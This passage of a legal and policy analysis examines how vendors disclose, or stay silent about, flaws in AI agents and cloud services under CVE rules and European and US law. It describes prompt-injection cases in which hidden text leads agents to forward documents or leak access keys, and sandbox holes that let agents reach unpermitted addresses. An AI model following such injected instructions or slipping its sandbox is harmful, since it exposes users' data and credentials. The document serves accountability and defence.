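A vendor might instead argue that a successful prompt injection is not a vulnerability. Rule 4.1.6 says that CNAs should not treat "the ability to bypass inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Exceptions include a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation. The rule is meant to avoid, for example, a separate CVE record for every virus that an antivirus program misses.

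Many agents have a filter that scans incoming text for hidden instructions. Such a filter is bound to be imperfect if David C is right that nobody may ever fully cure prompt injection. If an attacker keeps rewording an instruction until the mail agent's filter misses it, that alone should not qualify for a CVE record under 4.1.6. But a programming mistake that makes the filter skip all attachments should qualify, because it is a specific flaw in the implementation.

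Whether a filter is "fundamentally ineffective" is harder to judge, because the rules set no threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions an analysis of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against coding agents more than 85% of the time. A filter that failed at least that often could reasonably qualify.

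The exception used to depend more on what the vendor had promised. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gave the example of a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". That wording might have covered a vendor that had advertised protection against hidden text in emails. The current examples instead concern how well the technique works.

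In most cases, though, the filter is only part of the problem. When hidden text made the mail agent forward invoices to a stranger, the filter missed the text, and the agent could send confidential documents to any address. That unrestricted sending breaches an implicit security policy, so it fits the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability. The vendor fixed it by blocking the forwarding, without improving the filter. Microsoft seems to have taken a similar view of EchoLeak, which got a CVE record even though it was a prompt injection attack.

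Rule 4.1.6 is best read as covering the injected text that got through, not the theft that followed. The rules do not mention prompt injection, so a vendor could read them differently. But a vendor that is unsure should still assign a CVE identifier under rule 4.4.3.

### No duty to warn customers or look for past attacks

Under the "Notification" section of the rules, a CNA should pass a report to the CNA responsible for the product and should try to inform the product's supplier. The CNA must also give the identifier to the person who reported the flaw. The section does not mention customers. Elsewhere, the program states that it does not require any particular disclosure policy.

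A CNA also does not have to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw. A record does not have to include the start of the exposure window, the logs that the vendor searched or an indicator for customers. The rules do mention dates, alongside version numbers, as a way to identify the affected product. Hosted software often has no version numbers that customers would recognise, so its vendor could use dates to give the whole exposure window. Google gave only the end date for the Dialogflow import flaw.

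The CVE Program could reasonably answer that its job is to catalogue flaws, not to investigate attacks. Many CNAs are researchers or government agencies without access to a vendor's logs, so they could not search them even if the rules required it. A duty to look for past attacks and warn customers therefore probably belongs in a law or contract that binds the vendor.

### A flaw that could open any Entra ID tenant

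Microsoft's Entra ID controls who can log in to an organisation's systems and what they can open there. Each organisation has its own area, called a tenant, which should be closed to other customers. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) described a flaw that let Mollema use a token from a test tenant to act as any user in any other tenant, including a Global Admin, the administrator with the widest powers. The only likely exceptions were tenants in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for certain governments.

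An attacker who used the flaw only to read data would have left no trace in the victim's logs, because Entra ID did not record the creation of these tokens and the older interface that accepted them did not log requests. The attacker could have read users' personal details, security settings and some of the recovery keys for encrypted computers. Changes to the tenant usually left an entry in the audit log, but they appeared to have been made by a real administrator.

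Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide by 17 July. That took three days, compared with five months for EchoLeak and seven for Rogue Agent. Microsoft added further restrictions on 6 August and published the record, CVE-2025-55241, on 4 September. Mollema published an account of the flaw on 17 September.

The CVE Program's record *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, but its description only repeats the title. The record has the hosted-service tag but omits when the flaw began and when Microsoft fixed it. According to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* (2025), Microsoft said in its accompanying notice that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". SecurityWeek objected that this made a potential global disaster look like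 a simple problem that Microsoft had already dealt with.

Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack (2025) that the company had found "no evidence of abuse" and had issued a "no-action CVE" for transparency. According to Mollema, this finding came from Microsoft's internal telemetry. Gallagher did not explain which data the company searched or how far back the data went, and neither did Google in its statement on Rogue Agent. SecurityWeek wrote that Mollema also found no evidence of abuse, but Mollema, like Varonis, could not see other customers' systems.

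Customers could search their audit logs for signs of misuse. When someone used these tokens to change a tenant, Entra ID recorded the impersonated administrator's account name next to the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema, with help from two other researchers, wrote a short query to find this mismatch. The query leaves out changes to groups, because Microsoft's services legitimately make some of those with the same kind of token.

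The query finds only changes, so its log coverage is zero for an attacker who only read data. Suppose there was a 1% chance that an attacker had entered a given tenant, that half of attackers would only have read data, and that the query finds 90% of the others. Its overall coverage is then 45%, and a search that finds nothing lowers the estimated chance of entry from 1% to about 0.55%. This is a modest gain for a few minutes' work, but the query would be very valuable to a customer in whose tenant an attacker had created a new administrator account, because Microsoft's fix would not have removed that account.

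Mollema published the query 62 days after the fix. By then, customers who kept logs for less than 62 days had lost every entry from the exposure window. Microsoft knew better than anyone how its tokens appeared in the logs, and could have published a similar query with the CVE record on 4 September, or even in July.

Direct notice would have helped less here than in Asana's case. Almost every organisation with an Entra ID tenant was potentially at risk, so Microsoft could not have singled out a small affected group, and a good public advisory would have served most customers just as well. CISA later added a link to Mollema's post to the CVE record, so a customer who opens the record today can at least find the query through that link.

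### Coding agents and the people left on old versions

A silent fix is riskier when customers install the software themselves. Anyone who doesn't update remains open to attack, and may see no reason to update if the vendor hasn't mentioned a security problem. The vendor often can't write to these customers because it may not know who they are, particularly if anyone can download the software. A public advisory or CVE record may be the only warning that reaches them.

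Coding agents often fall into this group because developers run them on their own computers or build them into their own automated processes. In April 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported that researchers had hijacked three such agents by prompt injection: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The attack could reveal the access keys that the agents used. Aonan Guan found it with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

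All three companies paid Guan a bounty. The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid $100 in November 2025 and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. GitHub first said the flaw was a known issue that it could not reproduce, but paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, although Anthropic updated the security advice in its documentation.

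Anthropic's rating makes the missing CVE record hard to explain. By scoring the flaw at 9.4, Anthropic accepted that it could cause significant harm, which is enough on its own to meet rule 4.2.2.2. Customers also had to assess the risk, since anyone whose keys had leaked needed to replace them.

Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign CVE identifiers whether or not a fix exists. The companies might have thought a record pointless because CVE records usually tell people which version is safe, and they could not fully fix the flaw. The Next Web notes that the available defences against prompt injection are only partial. But users need to know even more when no version is completely safe, so that they can take valuable keys away from the agent or stop it from reading strangers' comments.

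### Two holes in Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that should block the agent's programs from reaching any internet address the user hasn't listed as permitted. If a prompt injection misleads the agent, the sandbox may be all that stops it from sending passwords or source code to an attacker. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025, and it had at least two security flaws.

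One flaw stopped the sandbox from blocking network access for users who had permitted no addresses, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Anthropic fixed it on 26 November 2025, and it received the record CVE-2025-66479. But the record listed only "sandbox-runtime", a software library inside Claude Code that most users had probably never heard of. Lyons (2026) reported in *Even Claude agrees* that Guan asked for a separate identifier for Claude Code, and Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library".

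Anthropic was right not to give Claude Code a separate identifier, because the current rules require products that share the same vulnerable code to share one. But a record can list more than one product, and CNAs should name the vulnerable products to the extent needed to identify the flaw. Anthropic could have had Claude Code added to the existing record or published a short advisory for its users that cited that record. Guan complained that people who had relied on the sandbox during those five weeks never learned that it had been "effectively off".

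Guan reported the other hole on 3 April 2026. If a user's list of permitted addresses included a pattern covering a group of addresses, the hole let programs reach addresses the user had not permitted. Anthropic replied that it had already found and fixed the hole, and closed the report as a duplicate. It told SecurityWeek that it had added the fix to the library's public code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, 2026). The hole got no CVE record, and Guan said the release notes did not mention it.

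Guan told Lyons that he did not dispute this timeline, but in his own research he found that 2.1.90 was the first safe version. By Anthropic's account, users of 2.1.88 and 2.1.89 were already protected. Under the CVE rules, a record should identify the fixed versions, so publishing one would have settled the disagreement.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's openness by telling Lyons that "anyone can view" the change. The code is public, but few users of a coding tool read the changes to its libraries. Attackers have more reason to read them because a security fix can show where the old version is weak. The change was public for four days before Anthropic shipped it in Claude Code, and users who update manually may have remained exposed for much longer. Publishing the code without an advisory therefore helped attackers more than it helped these users.

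Automatic updates are a better defence. People who had them switched on received the fix without doing anything, much like customers of a hosted service, but they still did not know that the sandbox had been unreliable for more than five months. Guan advised users who had an affected type of list and kept passwords or keys on the same system to treat the whole period as a "potential exfiltration event", meaning that someone might have copied their data. A careful user would respond to this possible exploitation by replacing the keys. Guan also argued that a broken sandbox is worse than none, because people without one know that they are unprotected.

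### The Claude Code flaws that did get records

Anthropic has publicly disclosed some Claude Code flaws. One flaw could let the agent read a file that the user had told it not to open. It received a CVE record in October 2025 although its severity score was only 2.3 out of 10, according to OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025). GitLab lists another, CVE-2026-25725, which scored 8.8 and which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.2.

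The closest comparison is CVE-2026-39861, a different flaw in the same sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* says that users with automatic updates already have the fix, and advises everyone else to install version 2.1.64 or later. Exploiting this flaw reliably also required a prompt injection, so Anthropic cannot have considered that requirement a reason to withhold a record. GitHub assigned the identifier, and the record appeared on 20 April 2026, less than three weeks after Guan's report.

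This record could even have given some people false confidence. Suppose a team updates Claude Code by hand and in April was using a version between 2.1.64 and 2.1.88. Someone on the team reads the new record, sees that their version is recent enough and doesn't update. The team is safe from the flaw the record describes but still exposed to the one Guan reported.

A later record, CVE-2026-55607, would have helped the team. According to GitLab, it covers versions from 2.1.38 up to the fix in 2.1.163. Updating for that flaw would also have closed the hole Guan found, but the team would not have learned that it should replace its keys.

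Anthropic now has more control over these decisions. Callahan's (2026) *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reported that it became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026, with a scope that covers the software and services it develops, maintains or distributes. CISA had encouraged such a step in April, when its official Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The program has also designed a pilot for AI companies whose models find flaws on a large scale, but the ordinary rules still apply to them, according to its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*.

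As a CNA, Anthropic is the first to decide whether a new flaw in Claude Code gets a CVE record, even when it would prefer not to discuss the flaw. But once a flaw is public, Anthropic's decision is not final. Anyone can still ask it for a record of the flaw that Guan reported, and if it refuses, the organisation that oversees it must decide. Even now, a record would show people who never updated that they need to, and it would establish whether version 2.1.88 was safe.

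## European law: when a possible breach must be reported to customers

The CVE rules allow a vendor to keep quiet about a flaw it has fixed, but European data protection law is stricter. A vendor that knows an attacker has reached a customer's personal data must tell that customer, even if it thinks the attack did no harm. If the vendor knows only that the flaw may have been exploited, most European rules require little of it until it knows that an attacker reached the data.

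### Who has to tell whom

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. When a company lets a hosted agent read its mail, the company is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor.

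A personal data breach is a breach of security "leading to" the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to them. Article 33, in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the processor to notify the controller of such a breach "without undue delay". The controller must notify its regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people concerned. The United Kingdom kept the same high-risk test in its version of the law (*Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, 2016).

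Because the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes the words "leading to", a flaw alone is not a breach. If a stranger could have read a company's mail for five months but nobody did, the flaw did not lead to unauthorised access. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, makes the same distinction in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), which treat a personal data breach as only one kind of security incident.

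A breach does not require bad intentions. ServiceNow believed that the people who had queried its customers' tables in June 2026 were researchers or customers running tests. If those queries returned personal data to someone with no right to see it, that was still unauthorised access and therefore a breach. The motive does affect how much risk the breach creates.

The GDPR also doesn't cover the loss of business secrets that contain no personal data. An invoice that names a contact person contains personal data, but a price list usually doesn't.

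### The web host with a faulty access check

One example in the EDPB's guidelines closely resembles a flaw in a hosted agent. In it, a website hosting company acting as a processor finds an error in the code that controls what users may open. The error lets any user see any other user's account details. Under the guidelines, the host must notify its affected clients without undue delay, and the clients must then notify the regulator.

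However, the EDPB notes beside the example that if there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw against any of the clients, "a notifiable breach may not have occurred". It adds that the matter is still likely to be recordable, or to amount to a failure to meet the GDPR's security requirements.

The EDPB does not make clear whether a host that finds no evidence of exploitation must still tell its clients about the flaw. A vendor's lawyer could reasonably argue that it need not, since Article 33 requires a processor to report breaches, and an example in an annex cannot add a duty that the law lacks. But the example makes more sense if the host does tell them. The EDPB expects clients to learn from the host's notice "whether" each of them has suffered a breach, which suggests that some clients will be notified even though they have not suffered one. The controller also has the duty to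 keep records, and it cannot record something it does not know about.

The EDPB also does not explain how thoroughly the host must search before it can rely on having no evidence. AWS could truthfully have used the EDPB's phrase after its full search in the AppSync case, and so could Google after its two-week search in the Google+ case.

### When a company becomes "aware"

The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a breach. The EDPB considers a controller aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB gives no separate test for processors, but says a processor "just needs to establish whether a breach has occurred" and then notify the controller.

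In another of the EDPB's examples, a controller loses a USB stick holding unencrypted personal data. The controller may never find out whether a stranger has read the files, but it must still notify the regulator because it has certainly lost the data. It counts as aware of the breach when it notices that the stick is missing.

The owner of the lost USB stick and the customer of a flawed agent are equally unsure whether a stranger has read their data. But the agent's customer still has all its files, so it has suffered no loss that would count as a breach by itself. This difference is hard to defend to the people whose data is in the files, because they face the same kind of danger either way.

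After an initial report of a possible breach, the EDPB allows a company "a short period of investigation", during which it may not yet count as aware. The company has to start investigating as soon as possible, and except in unusual cases it should finish soon after the alert. The guidelines give no general limit in hours, but in one example, a bank customer phones to report receiving someone else's statement, and the bank completes its short investigation within 24 hours. The bank also checks whether a flaw in its systems may have affected others. A longer inquiry into the details can follow the notice.

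By this standard, Asana's twelve days between finding its bug and writing to customers look long. If its records showed on 5 June that one European customer's data had reached another customer, Asana should have told the affected customer then. If it needed the time to find out whether any data had leaked between customers, the delay is easier to justify, though the EDPB would still expect such a delay to be exceptional.

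### Why the vendor does not judge the risk

A processor may not delay its notice while it assesses how serious the breach is. The EDPB sensibly leaves that assessment to the controller. For example, the vendor of a mail agent may know that an attacker copied forty messages, but the customer knows whether the messages contained delivery times or medical letters.

The GDPR does not set a deadline in hours for the processor's notice. The EDPB recommends that the vendor notify the customer promptly and send further information as it learns more. When one incident affects several customers, the vendor must report the details to each of them. It may also notify the regulator on a customer's behalf if the contract allows, but the customer remains legally responsible.

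In principle, the controller's 72 hours start when the processor informs it, because that is when it becomes aware. The Data Protection Commission was stricter in its 2020 decision on Twitter's Android bug. Twitter's American company handled the data as processor for its Irish company and was slow to pass on the news. The regulator held that the Irish company should have known several days before it was told, because a controller cannot excuse a late notice by blaming its processor. But both companies belonged to the same group, and a small firm that rents an agent from Google has much less control over how quickly Google reports.

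### Whether poor logs can protect a vendor

Under the awareness test, a vendor seems to benefit from keeping few records. If it had complete and reliable logs, it would find every victim and have to notify them all, but without logs it might never be reasonably certain about any of them.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk. The EDPB considers the ability to detect, address and report a breach in good time an essential part of these measures, and mentions log analysis tools as one way to detect breaches. It also warns that a controller that fails to act on an alert may have breached its duty to notify if a breach later comes to light. A vendor that refuses to look for signs of a breach is therefore in a worse legal position than one that looks and finds nothing.

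A regulator can punish poor detection separately from a failure to notify. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the EDPB, failing to notify can also reveal inadequate security, which is a separate infringement.

The GDPR's accountability principle also requires a controller to be able to show that it complied. The controller must document every breach, including those it need not report, and the EDPB recommends that it record its reasons for not giving notice. For a hosted agent, this duty falls mostly on the customer, although the vendor has most of the evidence.

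These rules put some pressure on vendors to keep good logs but do not specify how long to keep them. What counts as appropriate depends on cost, the available technology and the risk. Logs can also be personal data, as the EDPB notes, so a vendor has a legitimate reason to delete them. Google gave that reason for keeping Google+ logs for only two weeks. A vendor of agents that read whole mailboxes would find thirty days harder to justify, because an attack can go unnoticed for much longer and do more damage.

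A fine for poor logs also comes too late to help customers, who would not learn from it that their data may have been exposed. After a silent fix, the regulator may never hear of the flaw. The GDPR has no equivalent of the American presumption of breach, which would require the vendor to show that compromise was unlikely.

The law is least clear when a vendor has found some victims and can infer that there are more. If the mail agent's vendor finds 10 victims in logs that reveal only a fifth of attacks, it can be reasonably certain that it has missed others, probably about 40. But each of the remaining 990 customers has only about a 4% chance of being a victim. The EDPB's guidelines do not deal with this case. The safer course is to write to all 990, because otherwise about 40 controllers would not learn of breaches that the vendor has good reason to believe occurred.

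### What vendors promise in their contracts

Article 28 requires a contract between controller and processor that obliges the processor to help the controller meet its duties on security and breach notices, "taking into account the nature of processing and the information available to the processor". The contract may require more than the law does, and the EDPB suggests it could require early notice.

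Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* contains these terms for Google Cloud and for its office software, Workspace. *What "Data Incident" Actually Means in the Google Cloud Data Processing Addendum* (Sharp, 2026) quotes the notice clause as it stood in April: Google promises to notify the customer "promptly and without undue delay after becoming aware of a Data Incident". The addendum defines a data incident as a breach of Google's security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of, or unauthorised access to, customer data on systems Google controls.

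Google uses a narrower definition for its security consultants. The definition in its *Data Processing Addendum for SecOps Consulting Services and Managed Services* covers only customers' personal data, and only while Google's staff or subcontractors are processing them. It also excludes any earlier incident that the customer has hired the consultants to investigate. The cloud terms cover non-personal data, such as a price list, as well as personal data, such as a staff file, so in this respect they give customers more than the GDPR does.

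Microsoft and AWS used much the same wording in their standard terms in 2025. Both promised to notify customers without undue delay of a breach of security that led to one of the listed harms to customer data. All three vendors thus borrowed the GDPR's "leading to" and extended it beyond personal data. Under these definitions, neither suspicion nor the discovery of a serious flaw triggers notice.

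The reference to the vendor's own security creates another uncertainty for agents. If a thief logs in to Dialogflow with a contractor's stolen password and edits the contractor's agent, the customer's security has failed, and Google could fairly say that its own has not. If the thief then uses the Rogue Agent flaw to read another agent's conversations, they have bypassed a barrier that Google ran. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the agent misuses permissions that the customer gave it. A vendor might argue that its security held and that the customer let the agent send mail to anyone. The customer could reply that it never agreed to let strangers instruct the agent, which seems the better argument where the vendor controls the runtime.

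The duty to assist may also cover flaws that are not breaches. Microsoft silently fixed a flaw in the Copilot audit log that involved missing records rather than stolen data, so the breach rules did not require a notice. But customers used that log to detect breaches, and Microsoft must use the information it has to help them meet their security duties. This arguably includes telling them that their records are incomplete. The argument is untested, and a vendor would probably resist it because it could extend to many small faults.

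A large customer could avoid these arguments by negotiating a clause such as this one:

> The vendor will also notify the customer of any flaw that could have allowed access to the customer's data, if the vendor cannot rule out from its records that someone exploited the flaw.

Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms.

### NIS2: incidents and threats

The NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, generally covers medium-sized and larger organisations in important sectors, including cloud providers and companies that manage other firms' IT systems. It applies through each member state's national laws. Unlike the GDPR, it can apply when no personal data is involved. One incident can require separate notices under both laws, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains.

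Article 23 covers significant incidents. An incident is an event that compromises data or services. It is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

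The duty to tell customers is weaker than the duty to tell the authority. The organisation must inform the recipients of its services only "where appropriate", and only about significant incidents that are likely to harm the provision of those services. A ransomware attack that shuts down an agent for a week clearly qualifies. An attacker who quietly copies a customer's mail may not disrupt the service, so a vendor could argue that it has to tell the authority but not the customer. If the mail contains personal data, the GDPR requires the vendor to tell the customer anyway.

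The words "could cause" refer to the damage that might follow from an incident. The incident itself must have happened, so possible exploitation is not enough. The European Commission's detailed 2024 rules for cloud providers similarly treat an incident as significant if "suspectedly malicious" action has compromised data. A provider may therefore have to report an intrusion even if it is unsure of the intruder's motive, but it does not have to report if it is unsure whether an intrusion took place.

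A separate provision in Article 23 covers significant cyber threats and applies even if no incident has occurred. A cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm systems or their users, and it is significant if it could have a severe impact. Where applicable, organisations must tell potentially affected customers what they can do in response. Where appropriate, they must also describe the threat.

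This provision comes closest to a duty to warn about possible exploitation. If an attacker could only have read data, a vendor can convincingly argue that fixing the flaw ended the threat. That argument is much weaker if the attacker could have left something behind, such as a new administrator account in Entra ID, or taken a working access token, as in the Drift attack. In such cases, customers can still act against a present threat, and the vendor should read Article 23 as requiring it to tell them how.

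Even so, phrases such as "where applicable" and "where appropriate" give the vendor considerable discretion. A customer that never hears about a flaw also cannot complain that a notice would have been appropriate.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: reliable evidence of an attack

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, governs products with digital elements, which include devices and software. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and they cover products that were already on the market.

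A manufacturer must now report any actively exploited vulnerability it becomes aware of in its product. It must send an early warning to the national cybersecurity team and the EU agency ENISA within 24 hours, and more details within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them what they can do to reduce the harm. If it fails to inform them in time, the national team may do so.

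A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A vendor with poor logs will seldom have such evidence. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw in good faith does not trigger the duty to report. If ServiceNow was right about who queried its customers' tables, those queries would not have met the definition, although they could still have been a personal data breach.

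The Act also requires notices about severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intrusion into the system a manufacturer uses to distribute updates. This duty applies even if no vulnerability in the product was exploited, but only if an incident has occurred.

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that has released a security update will also have to publish information about the flaw it fixed, including a description, the affected product, the severity and help for users. It may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update. This duty applies whether or not there is evidence of exploitation, so it largely rules out silent fixes for the products it covers. If Anthropic fixed a hole in Claude Code's sandbox after that date, making the code changes public without an advisory would probably not be enough.

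The Act covers only some hosted software. A product includes its "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. For example, the Act covers the online service that lets a phone control a heating system, because the heating system's maker supplies that service as part of the product. It normally does not cover an independent service that customers open in a web browser. The EU leaves such cloud services to NIS2.

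Agents fall on both sides of this line. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so it looks like a product. Dialogflow CX runs on Google's servers and looks like an ordinary cloud service. Copilot is in between, since people use it inside installed programs such as Word, but the processing happens on Microsoft's servers. That processing arguably counts as remote data processing for Word. If so, Microsoft would have duties for a flaw in Copilot that Google would not have for a similar flaw in Dialogflow, even though customers depend equally on the vendor in both cases.

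It is also unclear how the duty to publish fixed flaws would apply to the hosted part of a product. The duty is worded for updates that the manufacturer makes available and users then install. A vendor that changes its own servers might claim that it has made no update available. Regulators should be reluctant to accept that claim, because doing so would defeat much of the purpose of including remote processing.

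### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon relax the GDPR's breach rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Under the proposal, controllers would have to notify regulators only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor support both changes but oppose other parts of the package, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

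The June compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) kept both changes. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, also wanted an official list of circumstances likely to create a high risk and another of circumstances unlikely to do so. Such lists could help a customer decide quickly what to do after a vendor's notice.

The Commission also wanted companies to report all kinds of incident through a single European portal. Several governments objected that this would complicate the response to incidents and might endanger national security, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). The Council's position, announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), replaces the single portal with national ones, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

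None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition of civil society groups was still urging legislators on 19 November not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification. The simplification packages listed among Parliament's late November votes in European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) did not include this one. In early December 2026, the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold therefore still apply to controllers.

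For customers of hosted agents, the most important point is that the June text does not amend the processor's duty to notify the controller. A vendor would still have to tell a customer about every breach of the customer's personal data, including breaches the customer would no longer have to report to a regulator. The text also does not extend the definition of a breach to cover possible exploitation. However, regulators would see fewer medium-risk breaches, which could make it harder for them to notice that several customers of one vendor had suffered the same attack.

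### The British bill

The United Kingdom is updating its 2018 network security rules. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add duties for data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The version the government introduced in November 2025 would also require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres to identify and notify the customers a significant incident is likely to harm.

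This duty to customers is firmer than the one in NIS2, which applies only "where appropriate", because the provider must take reasonable steps to identify the customers at risk. The bill also covers incidents that could have had a significant impact, as well as those that did. But the duty still requires an incident, and a vendor could argue that a flaw with no sign of an attack is not one.

The bill had completed its committee stage in the House of Lords by mid-September 2026, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). ComplianceHub, a compliance website, expected the bill to become law late that year. It expected little practical effect until around 2028, because the government first has to consult on the detailed regulations. Those regulations could clarify whether a provider must warn customers when its records are too poor to show whether an incident took place.

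## United States law: when suspicion is enough to require notice

The United States has no general breach law like the GDPR. Most companies follow state statutes, which require notice once a company reasonably believes that someone has taken or opened certain personal data. Federal rules for health care and government cloud services sometimes require less proof, and a product liability doctrine can require a warning about a danger before anyone has proved an attack.

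### State laws: a reasonable belief that someone took the data

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), imposes separate duties on businesses that own personal data and businesses that only maintain it. An owner must notify each California resident if an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted information, or if the owner reasonably believes this has happened. Arbatman, in *California data breach law tightens with 30-day deadline, raises stakes for companies*, notes that since 1 January 2026 owners have had 30 days to give this notice.

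The vendor of a hosted agent usually maintains the data but doesn't own it. If the vendor reasonably believes that an unauthorized person acquired the data, it must notify the owner "immediately following discovery". The statute gives owners, but not vendors, extra time to determine the scope of a breach, so a vendor should not wait until it finishes investigating to send its first message.

California's statute does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. New York's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (New York State Senate, 2025) gives some guidance. A business may consider signs that someone downloaded or copied the information, used it to open fraudulent accounts, or has a stolen computer that contains it. Signs that someone viewed or altered the information can point to access. These are all traces of something that happened, whereas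 the vendor of the mail agent has found only a flaw and a four-month gap in its logs.

The list is not exhaustive, so a state attorney general could argue that an easily exploited flaw is itself a sign of access, especially if several strangers found it independently. But when each customer has only about a 4% chance of being a victim, it is probably not reasonable to believe that an attacker took that customer's data.

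State laws also differ on what the attacker must have done to trigger notice and how quickly the vendor must tell its customer. The Florida rules below come from the Florida Senate's *Security of confidential personal information* (2022).

| | California | New York | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker did | Acquired the data | Accessed or acquired the data | Accessed the data |
| Vendor's deadline for telling its customer | Immediately after discovery | Immediately, and within 30 days at most | 10 days after it determines that a breach occurred or has reason to believe so |
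| Exemption for low risk of harm | None | Only for accidental disclosure by authorised people | Yes, if identity theft or other financial harm is unlikely |

The difference between access and acquisition matters when an attacker reads something through an agent without obviously saving it. If a stranger opened a patient's file and the logs show no download, Florida's law would apply. A Californian company might argue that the stranger had not acquired anything, but this argument is weaker for a hosted service, which has to send a copy to the stranger's computer to display the file.

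The harm exemptions excuse a company from notifying individuals, but they don't excuse a vendor from telling its customer. As in European law, the customer judges the risk using the facts the vendor reports. To use Florida's exemption, the customer must first investigate and consult the relevant law enforcement agencies, then put its decision in writing, keep that record for five years and send it to the state within 30 days.

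Florida can fine a company up to $500,000 for failing to notify the state or affected individuals. Its statute sets no such fine for a vendor that fails to tell its customer, but the state can still sue the vendor for an unfair trade practice.

All three statutes cover only listed types of data. They protect a person's name when it appears with information such as a social security number, a driving licence number or medical information. They also protect a username or email address together with the password. None covers trade secrets, source code or price lists as such.

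Even the theft of invoices from all 1,000 companies might not require notice under these laws. California covers a bank account number only together with any code or password needed to access the account. New York also covers an account number that would give access on its own, but the number on an ordinary invoice usually would not. Access tokens are probably not covered either, unless they appear with data that is. A state law may therefore require notice about a single stolen email password but not about a stolen token that can open a whole database, as one did in the Drift attack.

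### The FTC: unfair silence and misleading reassurance

The Federal Trade Commission can fill some of these gaps because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices regardless of the type of data involved. FTC staff wrote in a May 2022 blog post that the Act sometimes creates a "de facto breach disclosure requirement". On this view, a breached company may violate Section 5 if it withholds information that would help people limit foreseeable harm, even if no notification law applies.

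Workplace Privacy Report (2022) noted that neither the FTC Act nor any regulation under it contains an express, general duty of this kind. FTC staff based their position on earlier cases. The FTC had accused the online shop CafePress of unfairly failing to warn consumers and others in time. It had also alleged that Uber's promises of reasonable security were deceptive, partly because the company stayed silent about a breach for more than a year. JD Supra described the staff's position as going far beyond state statutes because those statutes cover only narrow lists of data.

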